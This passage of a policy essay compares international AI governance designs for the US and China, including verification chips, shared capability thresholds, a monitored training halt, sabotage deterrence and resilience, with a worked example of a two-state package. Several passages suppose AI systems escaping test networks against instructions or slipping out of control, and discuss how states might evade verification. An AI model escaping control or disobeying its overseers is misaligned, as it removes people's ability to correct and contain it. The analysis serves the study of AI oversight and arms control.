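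Inspection also depends on the inspected state's permission. Russia could suspend its part in New START's transparency process by announcing it, whereas a state can't call off its rival's spies. A government that had neglected its intelligence sources because inspections were going well would struggle to check its rival's claims if inspections stopped. But a sudden refusal is a visible warning, while a spy network can fail without anyone noticing. A spy who can see a model's weights can usually steal them too, so espionage that reassures the rival about the race gives the victim a new reason to worry about it.

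Barnett and Scher's scenario creates a further problem for inspection. They ask how countries could leave their data centres open to sabotage by the right actors, so that each could stop the other in time. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse inspectors because inspections can reveal information that makes an attack easier. A government might accept a chip count that confirms what satellites already show, but would have much more reason to object to inspectors mapping the cooling system. Any inspection agreement would need to specify which parts of a site inspectors may see, as the INF negotiators did when they settled for one plant.

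If American companies lock down their weights before Washington offers inspections, Beijing will for a time see less and have no replacement for what it lost. It may assume the worst about what is happening behind the new defences. Announcing the two together would be less alarming, with a chip count or an outside evaluator's report available before the strongest protections take effect. Some protections shouldn't wait for a treaty, since a criminal group that steals a model endangers both countries. In that case the developer can lock the weights and still disclose how many chips it uses and when its large training runs begin and end. A rival can learn something about the pace of work from these figures, but they don't help anyone copy the model.

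## Combining measures so that they answer several fears

When a developer secures its model weights and also discloses its chip count, the disclosure offsets some of the suspicion that the secrecy causes. Several larger designs combine measures in the same way. They differ most in what they require of the leading state, which may have to stop, share what it has built, or leave its data centres open to attack.

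### Chips that enforce agreed rules

Under a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), each AI chip would carry a second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case, that monitors the chip's work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on the technology, distinguish verification from enforcement. With verification, owners run whatever they like and can prove claims about it afterwards, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed size. With enforcement, the chip blocks work that breaks the rules. Changing the rules requires cryptographic signatures from all or most of the participating states. A government that wanted to leave would have to manufacture chips without the extra processor, which would give its rivals time to react.

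Such chips could ease several safety fears. They could pause a large training run until the model passes a safety check, or require the developer to use a minimum amount of computing power to supervise each model. They could also stop weights from leaving approved chips, which would make theft harder. They would do less about misuse, because a chip can't distinguish a defender's search for software flaws from an attacker's.

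Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of assurance that address the fear of dominance. A balance of power guarantee keeps any state from getting too far ahead. States could cap the size of models, require the leader to share access to its best ones, or give each bloc a veto over the other's chips through licences that must be renewed regularly. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader advance but assures other states that its AI won't threaten their survival. The leader might promise not to develop anything that would undermine their nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons.

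Leading states would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, because they would keep most of the benefits of being ahead. A follower has good reason to refuse, since such a guarantee can cover only foreseeable technologies, and by the time an unforeseen one appears, the follower will be weaker and have less to bargain with. The follower does better to demand a balance of power guarantee while it still has leverage. Aarne and Petrie consider both kinds of guarantee speculative, but they think some limits on the balance of power would be technically feasible, whereas verifying a sovereignty guarantee might eventually require monitoring a country's whole research system. Two governments could therefore agree on the chip and still disagree about what it should be used to guarantee.

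They would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build its own guarantee processor, and that every device could carry both and lock itself if their outputs differ. This might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Inspectors would also extensively test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one device from a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. By the same formula, the chance for a batch of 100 is only about 10%. Sampling therefore protects much better against a secret training run, which needs many compromised chips, than against the theft of a model, which might need only one.

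### Thresholds that bind both sides

Two states could instead agree on a capability threshold and on what both will do when either one's model crosses it. This eases the fear of haste, because a developer that stops to test knows its rival has to stop too. It could also support the kind of restraint Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which each side slows down as long as it can see the other doing the same.

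*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects a voluntary moratorium of this kind. It argues that armed forces want the hazardous abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the halt, and that without verification each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on. The first objection is weaker for a threshold based on disobedience than for one based on skill at cyberattack. A model that breaks out of its test network against instructions is a nuisance to armies as well as civilians, so an army would give up less by agreeing to halt there.

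Some contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and suggest an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. This separation would make it easier to apply a threshold only to civilian developers, but the general-purpose models that Hickey describes make military and civilian applications hard to separate.

A threshold also needs a response. IFP proposes that when automated AI research passes a level likely to pose severe risks, governments should give companies incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving more customers, building new applications, making AI safer or making society more resilient. Progress might still be much faster than today. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to draw up the thresholds and plans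 in advance, but IFP isn't asking anyone to commit to them yet. It also recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to develop guidelines jointly.

A company that follows this plan keeps earning money, so it has less reason to evade the rule than it would during a full pause. The plan directly addresses the fear of a sudden jump but does little about the fear of dominance, since the leader stays ahead. Misuse could also increase as more people use powerful models.

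The plan is also hard to verify because customer service and automated research both consist largely of running existing models. A data centre that drafts customers' emails and one that runs thousands of automated researchers may draw the same power, so a rival would need usage records or an inspector to tell them apart. IFP acknowledges that the tools for this are immature and that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on them. It warns that without better tools, an effort to pace AI development could turn into a pause.

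### A monitored halt

The most restrictive design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presented a draft treaty at IASEAI'26, a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforces these limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that.
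- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
- Researchers may not work on methods that advance AI towards superintelligence or that would undermine verification.

If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a cluster of 16 would take about two years to reach the banned level but only about a week to reach the level that needs approval. The rule on chips therefore makes a banned run slow to carry out in secret, but some runs that need monitoring could still go undetected.

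Scher and colleagues include a ban on research because better methods would defeat a limit on computing power. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit three years from now would produce a model that would take 27 times as much computing today. They expect verification of the research ban to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and to be easier because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

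A halt, if it worked, would ease the fears of haste, dominance and a sudden jump at once, since nobody would be developing more advanced models. The fear that existing models will be misused would remain. Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would also give up the American lead, forgo useful advances and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so the coalition would look for chips through supply-chain records, power use and spying rather than rely on voluntary declarations.

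The treaty depends on leaders believing that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that a halt is the best response. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government believes this now. They also think a deal between the two countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up, so the coalition would have to enforce the limits worldwide.

### Visibility backed by the threat of sabotage

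Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that states will hold back without the threat of force. They call their alternative mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They might start by spying on it, then corrupt its training or attack its cooling systems, and bomb its data centres as a last resort. A state that expects this has less reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because data centres are large, exposed and poorly defended against hackers.

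Letting states see into each other's AI projects is meant to keep the threat of sabotage from turning into war. A state that can inspect a rival's data centre can tell a bid for dominance from a chatbot service, and so has no reason to sabotage the service. The threat of sabotage also gives each state leverage to demand such inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to announce their likely responses in advance, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. An AI system might eventually carry out the inspection and report only whether the site is creating a forbidden model.

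Critics doubt that the threat is credible and that it would have the intended effects. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that intelligence would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in what he and two colleagues have called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

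In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that many of these dangers come from the race itself, whatever strategy states adopt. They do name a trigger: a large fleet of AI systems that designs its successors without human help. David Abecassis, who helped write the treaty, objected that such a fleet could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage would still slow the state down and that the threat could steer it towards less dangerous methods.

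The reply about the race is partly fair, since a frightened government might attack even if no one had written a doctrine for it. But a declared readiness to attack gives both sides a reason to hide their data centres, which would reduce the visibility the scheme needs. Covert sabotage is also hard to distinguish from ordinary failure because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, training runs are unpredictable enough to disguise many cyberattacks. A developer whose run fails because of a bug may therefore blame a foreign government.

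RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but if the two countries play only once, they end up sabotaging each other. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, so cooperation is easier to sustain because each can punish the other later. That threat of punishment works only if neither expects the next move to settle the contest.

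### Preparing to survive a rival's lead

Karl Mueller, who wrote on reassurance for Kreps and colleagues, also helped design a strategy that requires much less of the rival. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race or restrict its pace.

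Better defences could reduce the danger of preventive war without changing anyone's opinion of the rival's intentions. In Patell and Guest's model, a state that thinks domination would be ten times as bad as war attacks once it sees more than a 10% chance that the leader will exploit its lead. If better defences halve the harm of domination, the state can tolerate a chance of up to 20%. This strategy needs no treaty or inspectors, so it would still work if both failed. But it would not make a foreign developer more careful, and the counter-weapons may look like preparations for an attack.

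Mazarr proposes a related strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which adds more reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would try to learn as much as possible about the other's progress. He considers this enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that gives one side control. However, his advice on resilience includes hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would make it hard for a rival to count the chips in them. A government that wants both resilience and inspections should focus on protecting hospitals, power grids and water systems, and leave its data centres visible.

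Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives states a selfish reason to invest in resilience. He describes the competition as a long contest to accumulate gains from AI, net of the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that handles accidents well gains an advantage. This would appeal to a racing state as much as to a restrained one, so investing in resilience is a poor signal of intentions. But governments are likely to keep it up because it serves their own interests.

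### The designs compared

The judgements in this table assume that each design works roughly as its authors hope.

| Design | Fears it could lower | What it leaves or worsens | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that enforce rules (Aarne and Petrie) | Haste, accidents, loss of control and theft, and also dominance if the rules limit the leader | Most misuse, and any work on chips without the extra processor | Hardware that both sides trust, and agreement on which guarantee it supports |
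| Shared thresholds with the same response | Haste, accidents and loss of control | Dominance, because a crossing announces a lead | Tests that both sides accept, and proof that both responded |
| Moving computing power after a crossing (IFP) | A sudden jump and loss of control | Dominance, and perhaps more misuse as use spreads | A way to tell customer service from automated research |
| Monitored halt (Scher and colleagues) | Haste, dominance, a sudden jump and loss of control | Misuse of existing models, and exposure of secrets to inspectors | Leaders convinced of the danger, and worldwide enforcement |
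| Threat of sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Dominance and a sudden jump, if the threat deters | A new fear of attack, and wrong blame for failed training runs | Good intelligence, and data centres that stay vulnerable |
| AGI Rideout (Frelinger and Mueller) | Dominance, because a rival's lead would do less harm | Carelessness abroad, and suspicion of the counter-weapons | Money and time, but not the rival's consent |

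### A package for two states

A more modest combination could use measures that states can at least begin now. Suppose that a leader and a follower about six months behind adopt four measures together. The details and figures in this example are invented.

- **Monthly statement.** Evaluators whom both governments accept report whether any model in each country, including those in internal use, has crossed an agreed threshold. They give no scores. They report a crossing within three days.
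- **Training account.** Each government declares its large data centres and chips, and reports when each large training run begins and ends and roughly how big it is. Inspectors check a random sample.
- **Incident notice.** Each government warns the other when an AI system escapes or enters a foreign network, following agreed levels of severity.
- **Testing period.** After a crossing by either side, both stop large training runs for 60 days. They may still serve customers and do safety research. The state that crossed tests its safeguards, and the evaluators confirm the result. They can extend the period once, by 30 days.

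Each measure makes up for a weakness in another. A statement that the leader has crossed a threshold would alarm the follower on its own, but the testing period shows that the lead won't grow at once. The training account lets the follower check that large runs have stopped. The incident notices add evidence about safety, which a report of the crossing alone wouldn't provide.

In this example, a model crosses the threshold for automated research when it completes, without help, half of a confidential set of research projects that would each take a skilled person a week.

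### When the leader crosses first

| Time | What happens | What the follower sees and suspects | What the leader sees and suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month before | Both statements report no crossing | The leader has finished a very large run, so a crossing may be near | The follower's declared runs are smaller, so it may have others that it hasn't declared |
| Days 0 to 3 | The leader's model crosses, and the evaluators report it | It sees no score. The leader may be far past the threshold, or may be exaggerating the danger to make others stop | It has revealed its lead and worries that the follower will rush to catch up |
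| Day 4 | Both stop large runs | The leader's chips are still busy, perhaps with automated research | The follower's chips are still busy too |
| Day 25 | An agent escapes during a test, and the leader sends a notice | The model is dangerous, but the leader reports bad news | The follower may use the notice to embarrass it |
| Day 64 | The evaluators confirm the safeguards, and both resume | The gap is about what it was. The test may have been too easy | The follower may have improved its methods during the stop |
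| About day 240 | The follower crosses, and both stop again | It is testing under the same rule as the leader | It has to stop for a threshold that it passed months ago |

The first three days are the most dangerous. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which American participants considered what to do if China reached AGI first. Their views on how much the first country would gain affected how seriously they considered responses that might help American AI development but undermine stability. Chinese officials in the follower's position would probably be divided in the same way. The leader should therefore send proof that it has stopped its large runs together with the notice of a crossing, so that nobody spends a week deciding how to respond without knowing that the runs have stopped.

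The follower may also think the leader is inventing a danger. Aarne and Petrie warn that an unverifiable report of rogue behaviour might look like a trick to make others too cautious. They suggest that chips with verifiable records could prove the behaviour occurred. Until such chips exist, the evaluators could show the follower's experts a recording of the test, with the technical details removed.

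With a shared threshold, an attested crossing would give a rival an obvious point at which to sabotage the leading state's AI programme, something Mazarr complained that MAIM lacked. Before they start issuing statements, the two states should therefore adopt his promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Otherwise the leading state has a strong reason to conceal the crossing.

From the fourth day, both sides worry about what the busy chips are doing. The package could limit the share of computing power that developers use for their own research and let inspectors compare customer records with the chips' total work. This comparison would be approximate, since a company could disguise its own research team as a customer, but large-scale fraud would need many false accounts.

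### When the follower has undeclared chips

Now suppose the follower declares 100,000 chips and hides another 20,000. Its statements and accounts are accurate for the declared sites. When the leader crosses the threshold and both states stop, the hidden site continues.

The leader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the follower has a large hidden site. It then sees several months of clean statements and accounts. It would expect these 95% of the time from an honest follower and 90% of the time from one with a hidden site, so its estimate falls only to 29%. Even thorough inspections of the declared sites provide almost no evidence about whether a hidden one exists.

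On day 20, satellites find an unexplained building with heavy power lines and cooling equipment. If such a find is four times as likely when the follower is cheating as when it isn't, the leader's estimate of the chance of cheating rises to 62%. The leader asks to inspect the building, and the follower refuses, saying it belongs to the army. A cheat would refuse 70% of the time, but an honest government with a secret army site might refuse 30% of the time, so the estimate rises to 79%. The leader still can't be sure, just as American officials couldn't tell what Saddam Hussein's palaces contained.

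The follower's officials see that the leader has stopped its declared runs but may have a classified project of its own, and they can justify the hidden chips as insurance against that project. If the leader were the one hiding chips, the follower would go through the same suspicions, perhaps with less capable satellites for checking them.

The advantage gained by cheating depends mostly on how long the halt lasts. The hidden site has a sixth of the follower's chips, so if progress is roughly proportional to the number of chips, it gains about ten days of normal progress in a 60-day halt and two months in a year-long one. It would gain more if it ran AI researchers that worked well without large training runs, which is a reason to keep the first testing periods short. The calculation also supports the point by Scher and colleagues that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips,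 not on their share of the world's total.

At 79%, the leader could abandon the whole package, but it would then also lose the incident notices. A better response would be to resume its own large runs, explain why, and offer to stop them again after a limited inspection, in which inspectors would count chips and measure power without entering the army's offices.

### Objections and replies

**Equal limits preserve the leader's advantage.** If both sides stop for 60 days, a six-month lead stays at six months. Chinese state media have already objected to an American plan that combined a slowdown with chip controls, and Beijing would probably see equal limits as a milder version of the same thing. Unequal limits could narrow the lead. If the leader stopped for 90 days and the follower for 30, the lead would shrink to four months. But the leader may refuse, and if small leads matter a great deal,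 a closer race could make both sides less careful.

The leader could instead share some of the benefits of its lead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that other states could pay a market price for access to leading models while the weights stayed protected. This would answer the complaint Chinese officials made when Anthropic kept Mythos from them, but it wouldn't satisfy a government that wants to control the technology itself.

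**The whole package may fail if its hardest part does.** Suppose the chances of lasting a year are 90% for incident notices, 80% for monthly statements, 70% for training accounts and 50% for the testing period, and that these are independent. If any failure ends the whole package, it has only about a 25% chance of lasting the year. The agreement should therefore specify what continues when one part stops. But if the parts are completely separate, a state that values the incident notices has less reason to keep the testing period, because it can drop the testing period and still receive the notices. The two governments could agree that a breach suspends the next stage of cooperation but never the notices.

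**A single verification system is a single point of failure.** If every measure relied on one kind of chip or one team of evaluators, a hidden flaw could give a government false results from all of them at once. Two methods that each miss 20% of violations together miss only 4% if their errors are independent. The errors aren't independent if both methods start from the same list of declared data centres, because both will miss every undeclared one. IFP therefore wants intelligence agencies to look for unreported data centres independently. It also proposes a contest in which teams run real AI work under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without detection or for catching cheats. Such a contest would reveal shared flaws with less harm than a real violation would.

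**Requiring a pause when a model crosses a threshold rewards weak testing.** A developer that tests thoroughly finds more crossings and has to stop more often. Suppose a developer loses 10 units of value by pausing, and its model has crossed the threshold. A thorough test detects this 90% of the time and a lax one 40%, so lax testing reduces the developer's expected loss by 5. If half of missed crossings are discovered later, the penalty for each discovered one has to be at least 20, twice the loss from pausing, to remove the incentive.

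Such a penalty would punish honest mistakes, so it should apply only to a developer that departed from the agreed test. It helps more to let outsiders choose the tasks and to require a test after every training run above a certain size, whether or not the developer suspects a crossing. IFP's rule that companies may keep serving customers also makes the pause less expensive, which reduces the temptation to hide a crossing. A follower might instead announce a false crossing to make the leader stop, so the evaluators should have to confirm the crossing before the testing period begins.

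### What to adopt first

Incident notices can come first, because the United States and China have already announced a channel for them and don't have to agree on any threshold. Evaluators from both sides could then practise issuing statements about public models, which would show each government how the other interprets the results without revealing anything new. After that, the two governments could produce training accounts for a few declared sites, and finally agree to a testing period of perhaps two weeks before they try 60 days.

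Scher and colleagues also recommend proceeding in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. They warn against waiting too long, because chips keep spreading and governments may start building secret data centres. States should therefore begin work on chip security and inspection tools alongside the incident notices, even though they couldn't rely on either for years. If automated research speeds up before the training accounts exist, the two governments may have to attempt a testing period that only satellites and spies can check.

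A measure is better kept out of a package when it works without the rival's cooperation. Neither government needs a treaty to repair its hospitals' software. A measure is also better kept separate when delay is dangerous or when a larger deal would expose it to unrelated disputes. For example, an incident channel tied to the US-China trade consultations might close because of an argument about tariffs.

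Designers can sort the measures in a package by whether each would still be worth having if the others collapsed. Incident notices would be, but a monthly statement probably wouldn't, at least for a follower that fears dominance. The follower would learn that the leader had crossed a threshold but have no evidence that the leader had stopped. Governments should therefore adopt the statement and the testing period together, and agree on how to verify the pause before either side has anything to announce.
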